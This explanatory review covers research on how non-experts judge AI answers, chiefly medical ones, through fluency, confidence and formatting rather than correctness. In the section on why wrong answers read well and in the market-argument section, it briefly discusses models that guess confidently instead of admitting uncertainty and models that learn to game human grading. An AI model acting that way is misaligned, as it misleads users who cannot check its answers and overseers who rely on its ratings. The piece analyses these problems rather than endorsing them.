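# How non-experts judge expert-level AI answers: fluency, confidence and formatting in place of correctness

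## What it means to check expert work without expertise

People without training in medicine, law or science now ask AI chatbots questions in those fields, and often cannot check the answers. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied how such readers decide what to believe. Much of this research examines how much readers respond to correctness and how much to features anyone can see, such as length, tone, citations and layout. A medical example shows why the two are hard to separate.

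Suppose someone reports a terrible headache that started suddenly an hour ago and reached its worst within about a minute, and asks what to do. One invented answer reads: "A headache that peaks within a few minutes can be a sign of bleeding around the brain, called subarachnoid haemorrhage. Most people with this symptom turn out not to have a bleed, but a doctor has to rule it out quickly. Go to an emergency department now." Another invented answer reads: "A headache that peaks within a few minutes can be a sign of migraine, and coughing or exertion can also bring one on. Most people with this symptom turn out not to have bleeding around the brain, called subarachnoid haemorrhage. Rest in a dark room, and see your doctor if the pain lasts beyond two days."

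The first answer is right. NICE, which writes clinical guidance for the health service in England, treats a sudden severe headache that peaks within one to five minutes as a red flag for this kind of bleed. It tells clinicians outside acute hospitals to send anyone with a suspected bleed to an emergency department immediately. Early treatment helps to prevent a second bleed, and the diagnostic brain scan is most accurate in the first six hours, so spending two days in a dark room could seriously harm the person. The second answer is wrong only in its advice, and every factual statement in it is true. Such headaches do occur with migraine, coughing and exertion, and most people who have one have no bleed.

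A lay reader can see that both answers are short, calm and grammatical, explain before they advise, and use the same technical term, but none of these features distinguishes them. To tell them apart, a reader has to know that the speed of onset matters, and that a small chance of a bleed is reason enough to investigate. A careful reader might pick the first answer anyway because hospital is the safer choice. That is a sensible rule about risk, but it would favour the same answer even for a headache that needed no hospital care.

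The rule also fails when the wrong advice sounds prudent. The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) reported that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, had advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and potentially dangerous, according to Search Engine Journal. Avoiding fat is familiar health advice, and probably few readers without training would have questioned it. Google disputed the reporting, saying that many of the examples came from incomplete screenshots and that the vast majority of its summaries were factual. It then switched the summaries off for certain medical queries, as Stuff (2026) reported.

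Readers can look things up, but they seem to do so mainly when something looks wrong. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of chatbot users, one participant reported checking answers only if they "seem wrong or unclear to me", and another described following a gut instinct when an answer seemed strange. Some also checked more when the stakes were higher, and 11% said they did not check at all. In most cases, people appeared not to check because they lacked knowledge of the field. These are self-reports, so they may overstate how carefully people check. Even so, a reader who checks only what looks wrong will accept the second headache answer.

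### Non-experts, surface cues and overreliance

A *non-expert*, or lay reader, is someone who lacks the training to tell whether an answer in a given field is correct. A heart surgeon reading a tax opinion is therefore a non-expert. A *surface cue* is a feature that a reader can see without subject knowledge, such as length, confident tone, citations, technical vocabulary or formatting. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) groups several of these cues as "expert mimicry" and warns that users may mistake stylistic polish for reliability. The difficulty is older than AI. Economists use the term "credence good" for a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after buying it, and psychologists study processing fluency, the ease of reading that people tend to take as a sign of truth.

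*Overreliance* means following AI output when it is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues also count giving an AI system a task it should not have, but the narrower definition is easier to measure, and most experiments use something close to it. Experts overrely too. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without asking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. The doctor could have caught the error but didn't try, whereas a lay reader may try hard and still miss it. A reminder to think twice may therefore help the doctor but do little for someone who doesn't know what to look for.

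### Why a wrong answer reads as well as a right one

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, writes text one piece at a time, usually a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for each possible next piece given the text so far, picks one, adds it and repeats. Developers set those probabilities by training the model on an enormous amount of text, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that this training aims for plausible continuations, not true ones. When the model lacks the answer, the most probable continuation is still fluent and confident-looking. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show why a model can write fluently and still get facts wrong. It learns spelling almost perfectly because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so the model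 can only guess it unless the training text includes it often enough. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday in May 2025 and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, all correctly formatted.

Kalai and colleagues also estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training, even if the text contains no errors. Developers then train the model further, partly on human ratings of its answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), which removes many errors. But most of the tests developers use to compare models award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that says "I don't know" when unsure. The guesses also tend to be specific,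 such as "September 30" when "sometime in autumn" would be honest, so a lay reader who takes precision as a sign of knowledge will find it in guesses as well as in well-founded answers.

### One hundred answers and two readers

To compare readers, researchers need to know how each reader judges wrong answers in particular. The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that a reader accepts as correct. The *verification gap* is the share of wrong answers that experts catch minus the share that non-experts catch on the same material.

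In a hypothetical example, a chatbot gives 100 answers to medical questions, 70 right and 30 wrong. A lay reader and an expert each accept or reject every answer.

| | Lay reader | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 70) | 66 | 66 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | 24 | 9 |
| False positive rate | 80% | 30% |
| Share of wrong answers caught | 20% | 70% |
| Wrong answers among all those accepted | 24 of 90 (27%) | 9 of 75 (12%) |
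| Correct judgments (of 100) | 72 | 87 |

The verification gap is 70% minus 20%, or 50 percentage points. Both readers accept the same 66 right answers, so the expert's advantage does not come from being more suspicious in general. This matters because anyone can reach a false positive rate of zero by rejecting everything, so that rate alone is weak evidence of skill. The lay reader's 72 correct judgments out of 100, shown in the bottom row, are only two more than a person would get by accepting every answer unread.

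The share of accepted answers that are wrong depends on the chatbot as well as the reader. Suppose a better model gives 95 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and both readers keep the same habits. About 4% of the answers the lay reader accepts are now wrong, compared with just under 2% for the expert. The better model reduces the harm, but the verification gap is still 50 points because neither reader has become a better judge. In practice, the error rate varies greatly with the model and the question. Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, reported a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek in which a fifth of the answers were "highly problematic", which may not mean the same as "wrong" in the table.

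### Preferring, trusting, acting and telling right from wrong

Studies of AI answers measure several different things, which summaries often conflate. In some studies, people choose which of two answers they prefer. A reader can prefer one of two wrong answers, or the longer of two right ones. Someone might prefer the second headache answer because it is reassuring and still go to hospital. These preferences can't be used to measure the false positive rate unless somebody who knows the field has also marked which answers are correct.

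Researchers usually measure trust by asking people to rate it, but trust is an attitude and a poor stand-in for behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, so a tired person may follow advice they only half believe. Records of real conversations are also limited, because they show what users type next but little of their private beliefs or later decisions (*Signals, Evidence, and Context*, 2026).

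Overreliance shows up in which answers people act on. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant before answering again. The researchers told the assistant which option to argue for. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% for the always-right assistant and 48% for the always-wrong one. Jones and colleagues treat these two as equally persuasive, so the higher figure for the wrong assistant isn't evidence that people favour wrong answers. The questions were puzzles chosen for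 their difficulty (students in a trial run got 47% right, about what guessing would give), and a patient with a headache has more at stake than the participants did. But patients and clients, like the participants without feedback, seldom find out promptly whether an answer was right.

To test whether readers can tell right answers from wrong ones, a study must show them both kinds and have them judge each. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high-school graduates to judge answers by the model DeepSeek R1 to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew some science but not enough to solve problems at that level. Each saw four right and four wrong answers and earned a bonus of 25 cents for every correct judgment. Those who saw only the answer, with no explanation, judged 53.8% of the cases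 correctly, which is hard to distinguish from chance in a group of 25 people. They accepted 61% of the right answers, which implies that they also accepted about 53% of the wrong ones.

Palod and colleagues call their main measure "false trust", a name that is likely to cause the confusion described above. It is the share of accepted answers that are wrong (27% and 12% in the invented example), and it measures judgments of correctness, whatever attitude lies behind them. Their group without explanations scored 47%, but half of the answers they saw were wrong. With a more accurate model, the figure would be far lower even if readers were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

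### Where a computer can do the checking

Nobody needs to judge an answer by its appearance when a computer can check it, so all of this applies only to fields where a person has to do the judging. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step, and the community that maintains Lean certified it as correct within a day (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

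Even machine-checked proofs require some expert judgment. A proof checker confirms that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) stresses that no tool confirms that the statement means what its author claims in words. For the Riemann hypothesis, specialists in Lean and number theory had already vetted the formal statement, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, linked his machine checks to an explanation of why the theorems say what they should. According to *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), checkers that are sound, hard to game and take few resources to run exist only for formal proofs, running programs and the rules of games, so none can confirm, for example, that a sudden headache needs a scan. (That paper calls the lack of such checkers elsewhere a "verification gap", a different sense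 of the term from the one above.)

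## Why readers who cannot check fall back on how an answer looks

When no program can check an answer, a lay reader is much like someone collecting a car from a garage. The car runs again, but the owner can't tell whether it needed the new part on the bill. Economists call such services credence goods, a term introduced in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973). The economist Phillip Nelson had already separated goods that buyers can judge before they pay, such as clothes, from goods they can judge only by using them, such as wine. Darby and Karni added goods that buyers can't judge even after using them.

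### What a buyer learns after paying

Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe a simple model in which a customer has either a minor or a major problem and doesn't know which. A cheap treatment fixes only the minor problem, while an expensive one fixes both. The seller diagnoses the problem, chooses a treatment and sends a bill. In three of the four combinations of problem and treatment, the problem is fixed and the customer is satisfied. Only a customer who had the major problem and got the cheap treatment (undertreatment) finds out that something went wrong. A customer who had the minor problem and got the expensive treatment (overtreatment) never learns that the cheap one would have worked.

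Many questions to a chatbot are routine, and a plausible answer built from common knowledge will do. A few need more care, such as a question about a headache that peaked within a minute. Someone who has had ten good answers to routine questions has learned little about how the chatbot will handle a hard one.

In this model the customer at least notices when the problem persists. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) explains that other economists apply the term to goods whose quality stays hidden even after use, such as organic food. AI answers can be of either kind. A patient with an undiagnosed bleed will probably discover that the advice was bad, but a faulty contract clause can go unnoticed for years if no dispute tests it.

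In the model, if nothing restrains the seller, every customer gets the cheap treatment at a single price, and customers foresee this. Suppose the chance of a major problem is *h*, a solved problem is worth *v* to the customer, and getting a diagnosis costs *d*. The cheap treatment works with probability 1 − *h*, so the customer should buy only if (1 − *h*)*v* − *d* is at least the price. A chatbot that costs almost nothing easily meets this condition. However, the formula leaves out any harm from a failed treatment. That makes sense for a car that still won't start, but someone who rests in a dark room on a chatbot's advice instead of going to hospital may end up worse off than if they had never asked.

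The model also assumes that sellers know the right treatment and may choose to cheat. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention sellers who differ in their ability to diagnose, but leave them out of the model. An AI developer, however, seldom knows that a particular answer is wrong, so the theory explains why buyers miss poor quality better than it explains where the poor quality comes from.

### Which protections carry over to AI answers

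Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that competition and pricing alone keep sellers honest under certain conditions. The most important is that at least one of two rules holds. Under *liability*, sellers must provide a treatment good enough to solve the problem. Under *verifiability*, customers can see which treatment they got, so sellers can't charge for one they didn't provide.

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter then tested both rules in a laboratory market with 936 participants, who traded as buyers and sellers for 16 rounds. With neither rule, participants achieved 18% of the possible gains from trade. Liability raised that to 84%. With verifiability alone, they achieved 16%, although the theory predicted that it would work as well as liability. In both markets without liability, buyers earned less on average than if they had stayed out of the market. Even with neither rule, 27% of sellers gave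 the appropriate treatment in every round.

Liability in the laboratory was perfect because the rules made it impossible for sellers to undertreat. Real liability is weaker, especially in medicine. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that a good treatment can fail through bad luck, and that a court can hardly measure whether a patient is still in pain. Someone harmed by AI advice would face the same difficulties, and how much a developer owes them will depend on the country and the contract. A client is better off when a doctor or lawyer uses the AI and passes on the result, because the client can still hold that professional responsible.

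Citations make an answer partly verifiable. Dulleck and Kerschbamer open their paper with the advice to ask a mechanic to put the replaced part in the boot of the car. This helps only if the part came from that car and the owner can tell an oil filter from an air filter. Similarly, a reader can confirm that a cited court judgment exists, but may take it as evidence without being able to tell whether it supports the claim.

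Second opinions protect buyers when a diagnosis is cheap. In one version of the model, customers first visit a garage that does only minor repairs at a low price, and go elsewhere if it recommends a major one. The first garage has no reason to exaggerate, because it would lose the customer. A second opinion from another chatbot costs almost nothing, but its value depends on whether the two make different mistakes. If each is wrong on 30% of questions and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on only 9%. If they learned the same mistakes from the same texts, both are wrong on close to 30%, and their agreement is very weak evidence that they are right. When they disagree, the reader knows that at least one is wrong, but still has to choose between them or pay a human expert who could settle the matter.

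Pricing may also work against the reader. In the model, when verifiability is the only safeguard, sellers are honest with customers only if both treatments earn the same profit. A subscription costs the user the same whether the developer uses a little computing power on an answer or a lot, so the quick answer is more profitable. Developers who want to keep their customers have reason not to exploit this, but less reason to take care over answers whose quality nobody can see.

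### Easy reading and judged truth

Readers who can't judge the quality of an answer may rely on how easy it is to read, which psychologists have studied as processing fluency. Schwarz (2023) argues that people use the same feeling of ease to judge both beauty and truth, so something can seem attractive and true for reasons unrelated to either.

In the classic demonstration, Reber and Schwarz's *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999), 229 undergraduates read 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder. The students judged the easy-to-read statements true more often, but the effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. Aktepe and Heck ran two online studies with high-contrast and low-contrast text for *Revisiting the effect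 of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (2025), and contrast made no difference to judged truth. Participants did read the high-contrast statements faster, so contrast had affected how easy the text was to read. After combining their results with earlier ones, they concluded that the effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

The evidence for the effect of repetition is much stronger. People read a statement more easily the second time and also tend to rate it as truer. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. Roughly, this means people would rate a random repeated statement as truer than a random new one about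 60% of the time. The effect persists when researchers pay participants for accuracy or participants know the relevant facts, though it is unreliable for extremely implausible statements. Asking people to judge a statement's accuracy when they first see it can weaken the effect.

Fluency may not be the whole explanation. Ye and colleagues describe a rival theory in which repetition strengthens the links between ideas in memory, and a claim seems true because those ideas fit together. Under either theory, a reader who gets the same claim from two chatbots might find it more believable. The experiments mostly used single sentences, such as trivia and headlines. They make it plausible that AI prose gains some credibility from being easy to read, but they don't show how much a well-organised page of medical advice gains.

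### Confident advisers

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser's estimates were reasonable and the other's were too extreme. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the extreme adviser. Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), an early announcement of the research, describes a version with 24 stocks in which the advisers were right equally often. Two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident one. Price and Stone proposed that people use a "confidence heuristic", assuming that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. In the third experiment, the advisers' confidence also influenced how many correct predictions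 students thought each had made.

Experiments on witnesses seem to point the other way. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), by Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, participants judged testimony about a car accident. According to The Psychologist, they first found the confident witness more credible than the unconfident one, but reversed this judgment after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. After two follow-up experiments in 2008, in which participants chose between opposing witnesses, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded that people treat a person's confidence as a sign of accuracy only until they learn how well it matches that person's record.

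In the first study in *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), 184 people guessed strangers' weights from photographs, with advice from a fictional adviser. Some advisers claimed to be about 95% sure and others about 30%, and in each group some were right and some were wrong on the first five photographs. Participants learned the true weight each time. Confidence helped the accurate advisers, but participants gave low credibility ratings to those who were confident and wrong. In the second study, where feedback was missing or cost money, confident advisers were persuasive whether or not they were accurate. People were also less interested in paying to see an adviser's record when that adviser was more confident.

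So people do punish overconfidence, provided they see the errors. An AI assistant that was always wrong also lost influence when Jones and colleagues told participants the correct answers. Lay readers seldom get such feedback. If a confident answer also makes them less inclined to check, as in the second study by Sah and colleagues, they are less likely to find the errors that would damage the chatbot's credibility.

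People respond to confidence differently. In Palmeira and Heath's *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (2025), people who scored high on a test of reflective thinking tended to take high confidence as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation was predictable. Participants also saw more expertise in advisers whose confidence varied from one prediction to the next. This is sensible, since an adviser who is equally sure of everything probably isn't distinguishing easy questions from hard ones. Readers can't use this cue with a chatbot that sounds equally sure throughout.

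### How a useful cue loses its value

Judging answers by appearance was reasonable when people wrote them. A polished legal memo took time and training, which also made its contents more likely to be right. Studies of natural confidence reviewed by Sah and colleagues often found that more confident people were more accurate, though the link was sometimes weak or absent. People also seem to learn such links from experience. In Unkelbach's *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007), participants went through a training phase in which fluent, or easily processed, statements tended to be false. Afterwards, they judged fluent statements to be less true. Unkelbach argues that people usually judge fluent statements to be truer because fluency and truth tend to go together in ordinary life.

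An invented example shows what happens when the link between polish and correctness weakens. Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers to lay readers' questions are right. In the first case, 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones are polished. In the second, a language model polishes nearly everything, including 90% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones.

| | Polish mostly goes with right answers | Nearly everything is polished |
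|---|---|---|
| Polished right answers (of 700) | 560 | 630 |
| Polished wrong answers (of 300) | 90 | 255 |
| Chance that a polished answer is right | 560 of 650 (86%) | 630 of 885 (71%) |
| Chance that an unpolished answer is right | 140 of 350 (40%) | 70 of 115 (61%) |

Before looking at an answer, the reader should put its chance of being right at 70%. In the first case, 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones are polished, so right answers are 2.7 times as likely to be polished, and seeing polish raises the chance to 86%. In the second case, right answers are only 1.06 times as likely to be polished, and seeing polish raises the chance to just 71%. A reader who still judges polish as in the first case will be 86% confident in polished answers that are right 71% of the time.

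Suppose the reader accepts polished answers and rejects the rest. In the first case, this rule gives the right verdict on 770 of the 1,000 answers, compared with 700 if the reader accepted everything. In the second, it gives the right verdict on only 675, so the reader would do better to ignore appearance. The false positive rate rises from 30% to 85%, even though the reader applies the same rule in both cases.

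The percentages are made up, and real cues may keep more of their value than polish does in the second case. Even in that case, a lack of polish is somewhat informative, since only 61% of unpolished answers are right. But a lay reader cannot easily tell how much a cue has weakened, because that requires knowing which polished answers were wrong.

### From individual readers to the market

Some people fear that these habits let developers sell flawed AI systems for a long time before anyone notices. The argument runs roughly as follows:

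1. Buyers who cannot check answers reward the ones that look right.
2. Developers train their models partly on what buyers reward.
3. Models trained in this way get better at looking right, including when they are wrong.
4. The harm from wrong answers appears late, or people fail to trace it back to the answers.
5. Therefore, a model that is often wrong, or misaligned (pursuing something other than what its users and developers want), can sell well until the harm shows.

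The psychology above supports the first premise, although preferring an adviser in an experiment is not the same as paying for one. The second is only partly true, because developers also train models on problems with checkable answers and hire experts to rate other answers. The third depends on what training on human approval does to a model, which researchers have tested directly. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of that kind of training, has raised a related concern that models may learn to game the grading, because training rewards them for high scores rather than for helping people. The argument about the market requires only that some high-scoring answers are not good ones in cases where buyers can't tell the difference.

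The main objection is that markets have dealt with hidden quality before. Customers who get bad results stop coming back, experts test products and publish the results, and competitors have reason to point out a rival's mistakes. There is some support for this objection. In the laboratory markets without liability, buyers traded in 57% of rounds after a good treatment, but in only 32% after an undertreatment.

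But the same experiment gives reason to doubt that these pressures are enough. When buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, trade rose from 45% to 63% in the market with neither rule and overcharging fell, but overall efficiency changed little. Letting buyers choose among competing sellers lowered prices, which buyers could see, and increased trade. Yet Dulleck and colleagues found no gain in efficiency in that market, because sellers kept providing insufficient treatment.

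The AI market differs from that laboratory in ways that favour the objection. The participants knew only how sellers had treated them, whereas chatbot users can also consult reviews, benchmarks and news reports. A chatbot developer also usually sells the same model to doctors and patients, so a fault that doctors report may get fixed for everyone. A dishonest mechanic, by contrast, can limit unnecessary repairs to customers who know nothing about cars. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors may have other reasons to avoid surgery, but the difference suggests that informed patients don't automatically protect uninformed ones.

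For that to happen, an expert has to see the faulty answer. Doctors and patients ask different questions, and a doctor who never asks what someone with pancreatic cancer should eat won't see the bad advice. The Guardian's reporting exposed the pancreatic cancer advice. Without such outside scrutiny, the fourth premise is hard to dismiss for advice whose results take years to appear, or for illnesses that might have got worse anyway.

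## Experiments in which the public judges or uses medical answers

Researchers test lay readers on medical answers in two main ways. In rating studies, people read answers and say whether they find them valid, trustworthy or worth following. In outcome studies, researchers give people a medical problem and a chatbot, then record what they decide to do. People do poorly in both, but partly for different reasons.

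### Rating short answers by doctors and GPT-3

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) used 150 questions, and doctors' replies to them, from a forum on the telemedicine site HealthTap. The researchers had GPT-3, a language model that predates ChatGPT, answer the same questions. The journal NEJM AI published the final version in 2025.

Four physicians then judged whether each AI answer was accurate. They could say "yes", "no" or "maybe", with "maybe" meaning that the information was debatable or depended heavily on the situation. An answer counted as high-accuracy if at least two physicians said "yes" and none said "no". Of GPT-3's answers, 56% were high-accuracy and 44% were low-accuracy. For the experiments, the researchers chose 30 answers of each kind and 30 of the doctors' replies.

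Of the 300 people recruited online for three experiments, 294 were included in the analysis. In the main experiment, 96 people each rated ten answers without knowing who or what had written them.

| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
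| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Participants rated the high-accuracy AI answers significantly above the doctors' answers for validity, trust and completeness. The difference was about 0.4 standard deviations for trust and completeness. Participants' intention to follow the advice did not differ significantly between the three kinds of answer. However, they rated that intention while imagining that they had put the problem to their own doctor, so the result is weak evidence of how readily they would follow a chatbot.

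The comparison between high-accuracy and low-accuracy AI answers is a better test of whether readers can recognise a correct answer. Participants judged 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid, 8 percentage points lower than for the high-accuracy answers. Ratings of trust and completeness differed by about 0.2 standard deviations. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (*p*-values between 0.12 and 0.18).

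Readers may still have noticed a difference. All the differences went in the right direction, and an experiment with 30 answers of each kind can easily miss a small effect. A similar difference appeared in the third experiment, where 100 other people judged about 95% of the same high-accuracy answers valid, compared with 86% to 90% of the low-accuracy ones. Readers probably responded weakly to quality, but they still accepted almost nine in ten of the poorer answers.

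The 87% is not quite a false positive rate, because an answer that all four physicians marked "maybe" counted as low-accuracy even though none had called it wrong. Some participants may also have taken "valid" to mean reasonable or relevant.

### Why readers preferred the AI answers

Length cannot explain why participants preferred GPT-3's answers to the doctors'. The doctors' answers averaged 47 words, while the high-accuracy and low-accuracy AI answers averaged 44 and 40. The answers also did not differ significantly on a standard readability formula, yet participants said they understood the AI answers better (about 4.5 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for the doctors' answers).

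Doctors' careless writing may be part of the reason. In one example, an American football player asked how to tape his fingers to prevent injury. The doctor's reply had several typos, including "circulaiton", but warned that tape can roll up into a tight ring and cut off the blood supply. GPT-3's answer was tidier but omitted this warning. A reader who preferred it for its clarity would have missed the most important safety advice. But these were forum posts, and doctors might do better in a consultation or a carefully written letter.

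In another of the three experiments, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, which is about chance, and they were as confident when wrong as when right. This result may not hold for newer chatbots, which write longer answers. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of answers to real questions about drug treatment, ChatGPT's answers had a median of 186 words and the physicians' had 77. Evaluators at three levels of experience recognised at least 98.6% of ChatGPT's answers as AI-written. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026), a systematic review, found that raters often judged AI answers more complete or helpful than physicians' answers, and that the AI answers tended to be longer. Length may therefore add to the preference for AI answers today, even though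 it had no visible effect in the GPT-3 experiment.

### What changed when people knew the source

In the third experiment, Shekar and colleagues told participants that all the answers came from a doctor, from an AI, or from a doctor assisted by AI. They assigned these labels at random. High-accuracy AI answers scored 4.55 for trust with the "doctor" label and 4.10 with either of the other labels, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. Low-accuracy AI answers scored 4.09 with the "doctor" label, 3.93 with "AI" and 4.01 with "doctor assisted by AI", but these differences were not significant.

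Shekar and colleagues suggest that the label works only when the content is accurate, which would be encouraging because it would mean that readers notice accuracy to some degree. But a significant effect for one set of answers and a non-significant effect for another is weak evidence that the two effects differ. The labels also had no significant effect on whether people judged answers valid or said they would follow them. A participant in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) said that an AI label made them read "more critically", but readers can become more critical of every answer without getting better at spotting the wrong ones.

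Knowing the source affected the physicians too. Three of the original four also rated the doctors' answers, knowing which answers came from GPT-3. Six other physicians rated the same material without that information. Each answer's accuracy score combined the ratings of three physicians, with a maximum of 9. The physicians who knew the source gave the AI answers an average of 7.0 and the doctors' answers 8.1. Those who didn't know gave them 8.1 and 8.2, which was not a significant difference. The two panels were different people, but they scored the doctors' answers almost identically, so the second panel was probably not just more lenient.

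The physicians who sorted GPT-3's answers into high and low accuracy knew that an AI had written them all, which weakens the study's main result. If knowing this made them judge more harshly, some of the "low-accuracy" answers were better than their label, and the 87% overstates how wrong lay readers were to accept them.

### Using a chatbot to decide what to do

Outside a rating study, people have to describe their problem before they get an answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested 1,298 UK adults on this whole process between August and October 2024. Each participant imagined being the patient in up to two of ten scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance,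 and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the NHS website.

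Given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the best course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best action in fewer than 44.2%. heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement* puts the control group's figure for conditions at 47%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, so the chatbots seem to have made people worse at identifying conditions. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the best course of action, and all groups tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

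Nobody in the experiment was ill. Real patients may describe their own pain better than a symptom they have just read about, or they may be too frightened to describe it well.

### Where the right diagnosis got lost

A relevant condition came up in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+, or about 69% on average. When given the full scenarios, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, so roughly 26 percentage points were lost before users had a correct suggestion to judge.

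Much of this early loss seems to come from incomplete information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. One user in a gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The models also made mistakes. One recommended an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

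Two users given the headache scenario both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one mentioned that the headache had started suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly told that person to seek emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency in the model, since the messages were otherwise very similar. But the sudden onset was also the most important detail, and a layperson has no particular reason to know that. Nothing in the answer's style would have shown the second user that their question had left it out, however carefully they read the answer.

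Users lost at least another 34 points by leaving a relevant condition out of their final answer after it had come up. Poor judgment of the models' output can explain only this later loss. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. Random choices from the models' suggestions would be correct about 34% of the time, so users were only slightly better than chance at picking the correct ones.

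Even this later loss may not all come from surface judgment. Some users may have forgotten a condition from early in the conversation, or accepted it without thinking it worth listing. There is some direct evidence that tone mattered, since one user explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Among more careful users, one held back a symptom and used it to test the model's suggestions, and another noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms and steered it to the right diagnosis.

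### Ten laypeople and five physicians

The models in both of these studies are now old. *Faithful or Just Plausible* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) used ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model answered 30 questions once, all taken from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum for medical questions. Ten laypeople and five physicians rated all 90 answers without knowing which model had written them.

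The physicians saw clear differences between the models. They gave ChatGPT the best scores for accuracy, completeness and appropriate urgency, and the lowest for potential harm. The laypeople rated all three models favourably and similarly. For ChatGPT, laypeople had more difficulty understanding the answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete. For Gemini, however, they placed more trust in the answers that physicians considered more accurate.

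The contrast is less striking than it looks because the two groups answered different questions. Physicians rated accuracy and harm, while laypeople rated how easy the answers were to understand and act on, and how trustworthy they seemed. The three models may have been equally clear. A thorough answer can also be harder to read without being misleading.

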